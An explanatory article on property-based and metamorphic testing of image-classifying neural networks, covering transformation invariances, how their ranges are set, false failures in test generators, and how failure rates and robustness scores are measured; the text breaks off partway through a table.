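# Property-based testing of neural networks: measuring failure rates, finding failure modes and improving the training data

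## What does it mean to test a neural network against a property?

Property-based testing checks software against a property, which is a rule that the software's outputs should obey for every input in a stated set. A person declares the property, and a computer generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. The method took its present form around 2000 as a tool for ordinary programs. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples instead of from instructions that someone wrote. For a network that reads traffic signs, a typical property is that the network gives a sign the same label when the photograph is rotated by up to 15 degrees or darkened.

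### Rules, counterexamples and shrinking

Most software tests check one concrete case. David MacIver, who develops the Python testing library Hypothesis, gives an example in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). A programmer wants to know whether a project accepts new members up to its limit, and writes a test that adds three named users to a project with a limit of three. A failure would disprove the general claim, but a pass shows little beyond the fact that those three users can be added. A property-based test states the general claim, for any project name and any list of distinct users, and the computer varies the names and users.

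*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented the tool that started this style of testing, a Haskell module of about 300 lines. The programmer writes a law as a short function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck evaluates it on 100 random inputs. One law in the paper is that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to swap the order when writing this law, QuickCheck can stop at the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining them and reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], but reversing each one and joining them in the original order gives [2, 1, −2]. An input like this, for which the law returns false, is called a counterexample.

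In that case the mistake was in the law, not the program. This happens in practice too. When Claessen and Hughes tested a program they had written for matching symbolic expressions, they found several errors in their laws but none in the program. Tests of neural networks have the same problem when transforming a photograph makes its original label wrong.

Passing every test can also be misleading. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, and all 100 tests passed. They then tallied the inputs and found that only 19 tests had used a list with more than one element, because random lists are seldom sorted unless they are very short. They fixed this by writing a generator that produces sorted lists directly. The equivalent mistake for images would be to test a thousand half-degree rotations and conclude that the property holds for rotations of up to 15 degrees.

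Random generation also tends to produce large, untidy counterexamples, and the programmer then has to work out which details matter. Shrinking automatically searches for a simpler input that still breaks the rule. MacIver gives the example of a test for a password-hashing library. The test varied the password and five numerical settings, and required only that a hashed password should verify afterwards. When it failed, Hypothesis shrank the counterexample to an empty password with every setting at its minimum except the hash length, which was 513. The failure disappears at 512, so the shrunken example points almost directly to the cause, a fixed-size buffer in the underlying code.

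The testing library Hypothesis can simplify an input without knowing what the input represents. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains that Hypothesis works on the sequence of random choices behind the input. It shortens that sequence, or lowers its values, and runs the generator again. In the paper's worked example, a program crashes on lopsided binary trees, and each binary digit in the sequence decides whether the next node branches or ends. A few edits shorten the sequence from 25 digits to 7, which makes the tree smaller too. Because the generator produces every simplified input, each one still meets the conditions the generator guarantees. The same reasoning applies to photographs. To simplify a failing rotation, a tester should lower the angle, which gives another permitted rotation, rather than edit the pixels, which may give a picture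 that no rotation could have produced.

Something close to shrinking already exists for trained networks. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for mazes in which a navigation agent fails, even though its average performance matches that of humans. The researchers removed many of the walls from these mazes, and the agent still failed in the resulting mazes, which looked surprisingly easy.

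### The oracle problem

Every test needs a procedure for telling right outputs from wrong ones. Software engineers call that procedure a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, discusses programs that Elaine Weyuker described as non-testable, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. An image classifier poses a similar problem. People have labelled the photographs in its test set, but nobody can label every rotated, darkened or blurred version of every photograph that a camera on a car might take.

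Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way round this in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. If the map is large, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so a tester can run the program twice, with start and end exchanged, and compare the distances. They planted an error in such a program. It returned a distance of 34 in one direction, which would not have looked wrong on a large map, but the run in the other direction exposed the error. A tester needs to know the subject to choose such a rule, because this one is false for a map with one-way streets.

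A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester can check that a program gives equal results for sin(12) and sin(π − 12) without knowing the correct value. The relation doesn't have to be an equality. For example, a search engine should return no more results for two keywords than for the first one alone. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, adding the second keyword reduced the count from about 4.2 million to 8,380.

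A metamorphic relation does not check whether any single output is correct. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation. For this reason, Barr and colleagues treat metamorphic relations as partial oracles. If a relation is true of the task, a violation proves that something is wrong, but two wrong outputs can also satisfy it.

### The property written out

Let f be a trained classifier, x an input such as a photograph of a sign, and y its correct label. A transformation T(x; c) turns x into a changed input, and the parameter c controls the change; for a rotation, c is the angle. The parameter range C contains every value of c for which someone declares the property, for example all angles from −15° to 15°. The property that the sign keeps its correct label is then:

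for all c in C, f(T(x; c)) = y

A property that requires the output to stay the same under a transformation is called an invariance. A transformed input that makes the equation false is a failure, which is the same thing as a counterexample in ordinary software. A person supplies the label y once, for the original photograph, and the property applies the same label to all the transformed versions, which gets around the oracle problem. This assumes that the transformation preserves the correct label, which it may not. For example, a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

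A second form does without the label:

for all c in C, f(T(x; c)) = f(x)

This second form compares the network's answer for the rotated photograph with its answer for the original, so a tester can apply it to unlabelled photographs. The two forms agree whenever the network classifies the original correctly. When the network misclassifies the original, the first form fails even before rotation, while the second holds as long as the network gives the same wrong answer after rotation. Some measures, including the robustness score, avoid this ambiguity by counting only inputs that the network initially classifies correctly.

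Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, gave definitions general enough for both forms. They argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a network that drives a car, because it would have to describe everything a human driver does. But anyone can state a partial one, such as that the steering should stay about the same on the same road in different light. They write P for a checker, a function that takes an output and returns true or false, and X for the set of all possible inputs.

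- A network f is *locally safe* for an input x if and only if P(f(T(x; c))) is true for every c in C.
- A network f is *globally safe* if and only if it is locally safe for every x in X.

X contains every photograph that the network may receive, so testing can disprove global safety but not prove it. Testing can sometimes prove local safety, because digital images are discrete and two rotations that differ by a tiny angle often produce identical pixels after rounding. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels and angles between −2° and 2°, Pei and colleagues calculated that at most 95,496 rotations cover every distinct result. Their tool, VeriVis, tested complete sets of this kind for a range of transformations and confirmed local safety for 31.7% of the test images on average.

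For classifiers, their checker uses the network's own answers as the reference. A network is k-safe for x if its top label for every transformed image is among its k highest-ranked labels for the original. With k = 1, this is the second form above. A larger k is more lenient. With k = 5, a network may switch between two breeds of terrier without a violation if both were in its top five for the original photograph.

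A numerical output needs a tolerance, because small differences are harmless and a car can follow the same road at slightly different steering angles. Pei and colleagues call a network t-safe for x if

for all c in C, |f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t

Suppose t is 5°. A network that outputs a steering angle of 3° for the original picture and 9° for a darkened copy violates the property. Here too the reference is the network's own output for the original picture, so errors can add up. If that output is 4° away from the correct angle, the output for a transformed picture can be 9° away without violating the property.

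### One sign, five angles

Take one photograph of a sign with a speed limit of 50, so that y = 50, and let C run from −15° to 15°. A tester tries five angles on two invented networks, A and B, with these results:

| Rotation c | −15° | −7.5° | 0° | 7.5° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Output of B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Network A fails only at 15°, but that one failure shows that A is not locally safe for this sign. If the fifth output had also been 50, the tester would have found no failure, but the angles between those five would have remained untested. Network B gives the same wrong answer at all five angles, so it violates f(T(x; c)) = y at every one but satisfies f(T(x; c)) = f(x), much as the program that always returned 0 satisfied the sine relation.

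To shrink A's failure, the tester looks for a smaller angle that still fails. The tester first tries 11.25°, halfway between 7.5° and 15°, and the output is 50. The tester then tries 13.125°, halfway between 11.25° and 15°, and the output is 80, so 13.125° replaces 15° as the counterexample. More steps would approach an angle at which A's output changes. That angle may not be the smallest failing angle, because a network can fail at 9° and give the right label again at 10°.

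### Neighbouring methods and the testing cycle

Accuracy on a test set is an average over unmodified photographs, so it can stay high while the network fails on rotated copies of them. Attacks that alter pixels freely fit the notation above, with T(x; c) = x + c, but c then holds a separate number for every pixel. A rotation needs only one number, its angle, and a tilted camera could produce the rotated image. Tests of the training code check the program that builds and trains the network for mistakes. *An Annotation-based Approach for Finding Bugs in Neural Network Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2021) used Hypothesis in this way and found 94 bugs in 19 programs.

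The two kinds of fault are easy to confuse. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that a wrong prediction does not necessarily mean that the training program has a bug, because every trained model has some residual error. A programmer who sees a hash length of 513 can find the buffer and fix it. But a network that misreads a tilted sign may come from flawless code, in which case the developers have no line to correct but can change the data. Pei and colleagues found violations in all fifteen vision systems they tested, including five commercial services, so how often a network fails, and on which inputs, matters more than finding a single counterexample.

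The work therefore runs in a cycle. Testers declare a property and its parameter range, test the network on many transformed inputs, and measure how often it fails. They then try to generalise from single failures to a failure mode. This is a condition under which the network fails more often than elsewhere, and which a person can describe and recognise in new inputs. For network A, it might be signs that lean to the right in poor light. The testers use this description to decide what data to add to the training set. They then retrain the network and test it again on photographs that were not used in the retraining.

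## Which properties can be declared, and how far does each one hold?

Most properties that people declare for image networks are invariances, and each needs a transformation and a parameter range. The transformations have short formulas, but the range is harder to choose because a large enough change makes the picture unrecognisable or turns it into a picture of something else.

### Moving the pixels

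Give each pixel a position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture. Rotation, scaling, shear, flips and translation all move it to a new position by the same two equations:

u′ = a·u + b·v + δu

v′ = c·u + d·v + δv

The numbers a, b, c and d form a 2×2 matrix, and (δu, δv) is a shift measured in pixels.

| Transformation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by an angle θ | cos θ | −sin θ | sin θ | cos θ |
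| Scaling by a factor s | s | 0 | 0 | s |
| Horizontal shear by m | 1 | m | 0 | 1 |
| Left-right flip | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translation alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) combines the rotation matrix with a shift, so the transformation has three parameters, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv.

These transformations also change the picture in ways the tester did not ask for. Rotating by θ = 15° moves a pixel at (10, 0) to about (9.66, 2.59), which is not on the pixel grid. For each pixel of the new picture, programs therefore find the matching point in the original and take a weighted average of the four pixels around it (bilinear interpolation). The averaging softens edges, which matters most in small pictures. Many of these experiments use the German traffic-sign collection, where some photographs are only 25 pixels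 high, so a digit on a sign may be only a few pixels wide.

Rotation also leaves empty corners, which cover about 10% of a square picture at 15° and about 15% at 30°. Engstrom and colleagues filled these gaps with black in their main tests, and also gave examples with reflection padding, which fills them with a mirrored copy of the nearby picture. Reflection looks more natural, but it adds background that the camera didn't record. The original corners move out of the frame, and a shift or an enlargement can push out part of the sign too.

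A network that fails on a rotated photograph may be reacting to the black corners or softer edges that rotation introduces, rather than to the angle. A tester can check this by adding the same corners to the upright photograph, or by rotating the photograph and then rotating it back. If the network still fails, the tilt is not the cause. If a wider original exists, the tester can rotate it before cropping, so that real background fills the corners.

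### Changing the colours

The second family changes each pixel's colour values without moving the pixel. In the table below, p is one of a pixel's three colour values, from 0 to 1, and p′ is the new value.

| Transformation | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | p′ = p + b | b is the amount of light added or removed |
| Contrast | p′ = m + a(p − m) | m is the average value in the picture; a = 1 changes nothing |
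| Saturation | p′ = g + a(p − g) | g is the grey value of the same pixel |
| Greyscale | p′ = g | equal to saturation with a = 0 |
| Hue | h′ = h + φ | h is the pixel's angle on the colour wheel |
| Gaussian noise | p′ = p + n | n is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ |
| Blur | p′ = weighted average of p and its neighbours | a wider neighbourhood gives a stronger blur |

These definitions are common, but software libraries differ. Some change the brightness by multiplying the values instead of adding to them, so "brightness up to 0.1" is ambiguous without the formula. Programs also set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If b = 0.5, every value from 0.5 upwards becomes 1, so a white digit on a pale background disappears.

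The parameter σ sets the strength of the noise, but two pictures with the same σ contain different random patterns, so the tester must also decide whether the property should hold for every pattern of a given strength. If it should, the pattern is part of the parameter c, and no tester can try every pattern. For a rotation alone, a tester can sometimes try every distinct result, as Pei and colleagues showed with VeriVis.

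### Properties for traffic signs

Standard transformations miss some of the changes that traffic signs undergo on the street. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested two traffic-sign networks on noise, geometric changes and colour changes, then added properties designed for the task.

One of these was adaptive brightness, in which some parts of the picture become brighter and others darker, as happens when a shadow falls across a sign or its surface reflects sunlight. In the notation above, this is p′ = p + b(u, v), where the added light depends on the position. Ordinary brightness is the special case in which b is the same everywhere. So if the limits on b are equal, every failure under ordinary brightness is also a failure under adaptive brightness, and the adaptive property is at least as hard to satisfy. The variation in b across the picture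 also needs a limit, because if b could take any value at every pixel, the transformation would become an attack that alters pixels freely, which no shadow could produce.

Another added property varied the position, size and orientation of a single sticker on the sign. Both networks did much worse on these two properties than on ordinary brightness. The range matters here too, because a person can't read a speed limit sign if a sticker covers the first digit, so we would learn nothing about the network from a failure there.

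Berghoff and colleagues also combined transformations in pairs, such as a rotation with a change of brightness, since a real photograph may be both tilted and dark. A combination needs its own range, because a sign may be legible after a strong blur or heavy darkening alone but illegible after both.

### Why an invariance has limits

A 6 rotated by 180° is a 9, so rotation invariance is a sensible property for handwritten digits only up to some smaller angle. A flip can't be made smaller, so the tester has to decide for each class whether it preserves the label. A mirrored "keep right" sign means "keep left", but many warning signs keep their meaning when mirrored. Berghoff and colleagues flipped only the images whose class stayed the same. A tester can still use a mirrored "keep right" sign by declaring that its label should change to "keep left", which is a metamorphic relation but not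 an invariance.

Colour changes can alter or remove the cue that defines a class. A hue shift of 120° turns a red traffic light green, and greyscale removes the difference between the two if the picture shows only the lit lamp. A speed-limit sign remains readable in greyscale because it is identified by its digits. How far an image can be changed without changing its label therefore depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. For example, a blur that leaves a car recognisable can make a 30 look like an 80.

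A range that is too wide produces false failures, in which the original label is no longer correct for the transformed picture, while one that is too narrow misses real failures. The range should cover as much as possible of the variation likely to occur in camera images during use, without going beyond what a person could still recognise.

Researchers have often used their own judgement to decide how far a property holds. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture's width or height (3 pixels for small pictures and 24 for large ones). They chose these limits so that the altered pictures would still look similar to the originals, but acknowledged that visual similarity has no precise definition.

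### Setting the range by asking people

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) tried in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* to measure the range over which a property holds. Under their rule, a change that does not affect people's answers should not affect a network's.

To choose the transformations systematically, the researchers took an existing checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 transformations from two widely used collections, 45 matched one of these hazards, and 31 of those could also vary continuously in strength. The researchers ran the experiment on eight transformations, including frost, defocus blur, noise and contrast.

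The same parameter value can have very different effects on two pictures. Extra brightness may reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore set their limits on the visible change and not on the parameter. They used an image-quality score called VIF, which compares a changed picture with its original and equals 1 when no quality has been lost. They defined the visual change Δv as follows:

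- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the picture
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

About 2,000 people then looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and transformed photographs for each transformation. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The limit was the amount of visual change at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals.

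For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. These limits do not apply to other kinds of picture. For CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, the limit was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 for ImageNet.

The researchers also measured a second limit, up to which people kept giving the same answer, right or wrong. This corresponds to the form f(T(x; c)) = f(x), which compares the network's outputs with and without the transformation. For contrast in ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held up to 0.77, but their consistency only up to 0.28. A tester therefore cannot assume that one range suits both forms of a property.

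Fixed benchmarks do not match these ranges well. ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with each type of corruption applied at five preset strengths, goes beyond the human limit for brightness but does not reach it for noise, defocus blur or frost.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some networks, the result was inconclusive. Under noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. That drop of 0.45 percentage points is smaller than its estimated standard deviation of 0.61, so the test did not establish whether ResNet50 does worse on noisy pictures. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10 had clearer problems, losing up to 8 percentage points when the contrast changed. The requirement also concerns average accuracy across the range, so a network could meet it and still fail on particular pictures.

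The experiment does not give a range for tilted signs, because it did not include rotation and VIF suits changes such as noise, blur and altered contrast. Reading a number on a sign is also harder than deciding whether a picture contains a car, so people would probably tolerate less blur when reading signs.

### How often the test is wrong

False failures can outnumber real ones. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five programs that search for images a network misclassifies. They ran all five on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers, and each program produced 100 images per task. They also ran four of the programs on ImageNet, where each produced 20 images. Every search started from the digit 5 class in the two digit tasks and from the pizza class in ImageNet.

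The researchers recruited 220 people online to say what the generated images showed. An image was valid if people could recognise it as belonging to the task, for example as some digit. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed on whether it was valid. A valid image could still have changed from a 5 into another digit. Because the network had misclassified every image, a valid image was a real failure only if people still gave it the original label. The table shows the share of valid images that kept their original label.

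| Program | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | brightness, or patches of pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | faint noise on the pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | the numerical code from which a generative model draws an image | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | the inner layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
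| DeepJanus | the outline of the digit | 93% | 9% | not tested |

On house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label, so most of the reported failures were false. In the clearest case, Sinvad, people accepted 90% of the house-number images as valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Sinvad had often drawn a convincing picture of a different digit, which the network may well have classified correctly. This can easily happen when a search keeps altering an image until the network's answer changes.

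The house-number figures are somewhat uncertain because the pictures are small and blurry, and the two judges agreed on only 68% to 76% of them. The study also used one starting class per task, and none of the five programs rotates pictures, so the rates do not apply directly to a rotation of 15°. They do show what can happen without a declared range. According to Riccio and Tonella, the programs that edit pixels directly either did not limit the total change or limited only each step, and small steps can add up. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some digits almost completely white or black.

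Software can filter out some bad images. Two automatic checkers in the study use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds images badly if they differ from its training data, and the checker rejects those. Overall, the checkers passed 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. They made large errors in both directions, accepting every ImageNet image although people rejected 40% of Sinvad's, and rejecting nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers although people accepted 61%. Neither checker can detect a changed label, because an autoencoder can rebuild a well-drawn 3 as accurately as a well-drawn 5.

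### Writing a property as a rule

Some properties need no transformation, and a few hold without any limit. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) presented a small language, embedded in Python, for writing properties of any trained classifier. In each property, "Assume" states a condition on the inputs, and "Assert" states what must then be true of the outputs.

One of their examples is for a network that can give the same input several labels. The Assume part is "true", so it permits every input, and the Assert part requires that anything labeled "dog" is also labeled "animal". This rule follows from the meaning of the words, so it holds even for a picture of random noise and cannot produce a false failure. But it is weak, because a network that never used the label "dog" would satisfy it.

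A second example is individual fairness, which compares two runs of the same model. The Assume part describes two people who differ in one sensitive feature, such as sex, and match in every other feature. The Assert part requires the same prediction for both.

A lender could similarly write a rule that if the model refuses a loan to one applicant, it should also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income. Like other metamorphic relations, this rule can be tested without knowing the correct decision for either applicant, but it would be false for a subsidised loan that only people with low incomes can get.

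MLCheck does not draw inputs at random in the hope of a violation. It works in a loop:

1. It asks the model under test for predictions on random inputs, and trains a simpler model, either a decision tree or a neural network, to imitate them.
2. It translates the simpler model and the property into logical formulas, and a solver searches for inputs that break the property.
3. It tries each of these inputs on the real model and keeps the ones that break the property there too.
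4. It uses the others to retrain the simpler model, so that the imitation improves, and repeats the search.

The solver may choose any values that the assumptions permit, so the Assume part serves as a parameter range. If it doesn't exclude impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, the solver can return one as a counterexample.

### Requirements about what a picture shows

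Rules like these are easy to write for a table with an income column but much harder to write for a photograph, because no simple condition on pixels means "a vehicle is in the same lane". *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) lets people write the condition in ordinary words and uses an image generator to produce matching pictures. One of its requirements is that a driving network must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead of it in the same lane.

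The requirement that a car not accelerate within ten metres of the vehicle ahead comes from a Virginia law against following too closely, but is deliberately weaker than that law. Ten metres is closer than the law's guidance permits, and the car only has to avoid accelerating, not brake. Any violation of the requirement is therefore also a violation of the law. The same caution works for rotations. If people can read a sign rotated by 30°, limiting the range to 15° leaves a margin for error.

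The method has three stages. First, software labels the training pictures with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane" or "within 10 meters". For driving scenes, it reads these from a graph of the objects and their positions. For handwritten digits, it measures thickness, height and slant, and for faces, it asks a model yes-or-no questions about each picture. Second, the researchers select the training pictures that meet the requirement's condition and use them to adapt Flux, an existing text-to-image model. Third, the adapted model generates new pictures from the words of the condition, and a short program checks whether the network's output meets the rest of the requirement.

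The adaptation was necessary because the original Flux model, given the same kind of description, produced driving scenes in which the camera's height varied and other cars drove in the wrong direction. After adaptation, 91.9% of the pictures met their conditions according to automatic classifiers, though the average for driving scenes was 82.3%.

Mozumder and colleagues tested 19 requirements for digits, faces and simulated driving, using 1,000 pictures per requirement in each of ten rounds. They found failures for 17. To estimate how many of these failures were false, several of the researchers independently inspected 30 failing pictures in each of the ten cases where more than 10% of tests had failed. They reported false-failure rates below 11.5%.

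That figure is a share of all tests, not of the failures. The researchers multiplied the share of tests that failed by the share of inspected failures in which the picture did not meet the condition. If 20% of tests fail and a quarter of those failures are false, the reported rate is 5%, not 25%. Riccio and Tonella's figures are shares of valid failing images, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

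The difference matters most for one driving requirement, that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. All 30 inspected failures were false, because each picture showed a vehicle closer than 10 metres, yet the requirement's false-failure rate was only 11.3%. The sample contained no evidence of a fault in the network, even though this requirement is one of the 17 with failures.

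The researchers suspected that the image generator had not learned the distance properly. They removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the data used to adapt it, and generated 1,000 new tests. The failure rate fell to 0.1%, a single failure that was also false. The driving network had not changed, so the improvement came from better test pictures. Removing those pictures also made the test narrower, because the generator no longer learned from scenes with a vehicle at that distance.

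Two other results are hard to classify as real or false failures. The driving network very often broke the requirement to slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The researchers counted these as real failures because the pictures did show a red light, but the light was far down the road. In a separate test on ImageNet, three networks had to label any picture of a single insect as some kind of insect. One picture that all three got wrong showed a moth on a daisy, a scene with two plausible labels. In both cases the picture met the written condition, but the condition was too broad. Mozumder and colleagues suggested that a developer might add "within 25 meters" to the traffic light condition.

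## How is a failure rate measured?

Testers report two measures that readers often confuse. The average failure rate is the probability that the network fails on a randomly drawn photograph under a randomly drawn transformation. The robustness score is the share of correctly classified photographs for which a search of the transformation's parameter range found no failure. One network discussed below has an average failure rate of 39% and a robustness score of 3%, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the tester names the measure and describes the search.

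### Average failure rate and robustness score

Some photographs fail over more of the parameter range than others. Let q(x) be the failing share of a photograph x. This is the probability that the network gives the wrong label when someone draws c at random from the range C:

q(x) = P[f(T(x; c)) ≠ y]

The average failure rate is the mean of q(x) over the photographs that the network may receive:

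average failure rate = E[q(x)]

To estimate the failure rate, a tester runs n trials, each time drawing a photograph and a transformation and recording whether the network fails. If the network fails m times, the estimate is m/n.

The robustness score counts photographs instead of draws:

robustness score = (photographs with f(x) = y and no failure found in C) / (photographs with f(x) = y)

Leaving out the photographs that the network already misclassifies can make a weak network look better than it is. If a network classifies half of the photographs correctly and the search finds no failure for 90% of those, its score is 90%, even though it classifies only 45% of all photographs correctly throughout the search. Testers should therefore report the ordinary accuracy next to the score.

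Two networks with the same average failure rate can have very different scores. Suppose one network fails on 2% of every photograph's range of transformations. Another fails under practically every transformation for 2% of photographs, and never fails on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of about 2%, but a thorough search would give the first network a score of 0% and the second a score of 98%.

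Which network is safer depends on its use. A car sees the same sign in many video frames, at slightly different angles. A network with scattered failures would misread an occasional frame, which the car could correct by using the majority reading, while one with concentrated failures would misread some signs in frame after frame. But the network with scattered failures would be less safe against a person who can choose the angle of the sign, because it misreads every sign at some angle.

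### How the score depends on the search

If a photograph has a failing share of q, the probability that at least one of k independent random draws fails is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

For a photograph that fails on 2% of its range, this gives:

| Number of random draws | Probability of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 775 | 99.99998% |

With ten draws, this photograph would usually count as robust. With 775, it would slip through about once in six million attempts.

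Drawing more transformations can reveal new failures but can't undo those already found, so the robustness score can only fall or stay the same as the search continues. A score from an incomplete search is therefore an upper limit on the true score for those photographs. The estimated average failure rate doesn't have this bias, and extra draws make it more precise.

The formula E[(1 − q(x))^k] connects the two measures. It gives the expected share of photographs that survive k random draws. For k = 1, this is one minus the average failure rate. As k grows, it approaches the share of photographs for which a random draw has zero probability of failing.

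### Random draws, grids and gradients

Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of searching through rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture. They used ordinary networks for three collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Worst-of-k draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. They used k = 10. A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Their grid had 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 775 combinations.

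Gradient ascent uses the network's loss L, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. The search starts from a random transformation and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

new c = c + η · ∂L/∂c

The number η sets the step size, and the program moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value within it. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps. This method needs access to the network's internal calculations, whereas random draws and grids need only its outputs.

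The table gives the share of all test pictures that the network still classified correctly.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

For CIFAR-10, 60.9% of pictures survived a single random transformation, so the average failure rate was 39.1%. The percentages are not robustness scores, because they include pictures that the network got wrong from the start. The grid contains the untouched picture (an angle and shifts of zero), so every picture that survived the grid was also correct before transformation. Dividing the last row by the first therefore gives the robustness scores, which are 26% for MNIST, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 41% for ImageNet.

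The results also show that some pictures fail easily while others fail rarely or never. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 39.1% chance of failing, only 0.7% of them would pass all ten draws, but 20.1% did. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, but 47.8% passed. Similarly, almost three quarters of the MNIST digits failed somewhere on the grid, but only about 10% of the correctly classified ones failed on at least a fifth of it.

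Many digits fail only when changes are combined. On MNIST, 10% of digits failed under shifts alone and 29% under rotations alone, but 74% failed when the grid combined the two. Testing shifts and rotations separately would find failures in at most 39% of digits, the total if no digit failed both tests, and would miss at least 35%.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the networks failed because part of the picture had left the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. The grid still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

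### Why gradients do badly here

On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient ascent caused fewer misclassifications than one random transformation. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures against the rotation angle and horizontal shift. The plots contained many peaks, most of them too low to change the network's answer. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST, the plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

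Gradient ascent works much better for attacks that alter pixels freely, where searches from different starting points usually reach similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that searches over rotations and shifts get stuck at local peaks in the loss because they have so few parameters to adjust.

In a test on 50 ImageNet pictures, the failing angles formed separate patches rather than one continuous stretch. A tester therefore can't assume that a whole range of angles is safe just because the model passes at both ends.

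Some searches need no gradients but still use the results of earlier attempts. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried an evolution strategy, which keeps the worst transformation found so far and draws the next one near it. The search widens when it finds a worse transformation and narrows when it doesn't. On an ordinary MNIST network, accuracy was 37.6% with 10 attempts and 37.9% with 100, so the extra attempts did not help. Worst-of-10 reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and the grid of 775 reduced it to zero. Barbany Mayor suggests that drawing near the worst transformation found so far may neglect the edges of the range, where failures are common.

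The grid has weaknesses too. Its angles are 2° apart, so it would always miss a failure that occurs only between 6.5° and 7.5°, while a random draw could land there. The number of combinations also multiplies with every added parameter. If a tester added 31 values of shear and 5 values for each of two scale factors, the 775 combinations for each picture would become 600,625. With random draws, the tester can stop after any number, however many parameters there are.

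### Trying every distinct picture

As mentioned earlier, Pei and colleagues built VeriVis to test every distinct picture that a transformation can produce.

For a rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel around a circle. It rounds the pixel's position to the nearest place on the grid, so the pixel jumps only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis calculates the angle of every crossing for every pixel and sorts these angles into one list. No pixel jumps between two neighbouring angles on the list, so the picture stays the same and VeriVis needs to test only one angle from each gap.

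The table shows the maximum number of values to test for one picture.

| Transformation | Range | 224 × 224 pixels | 299 × 299 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 200 | 200 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 400 |
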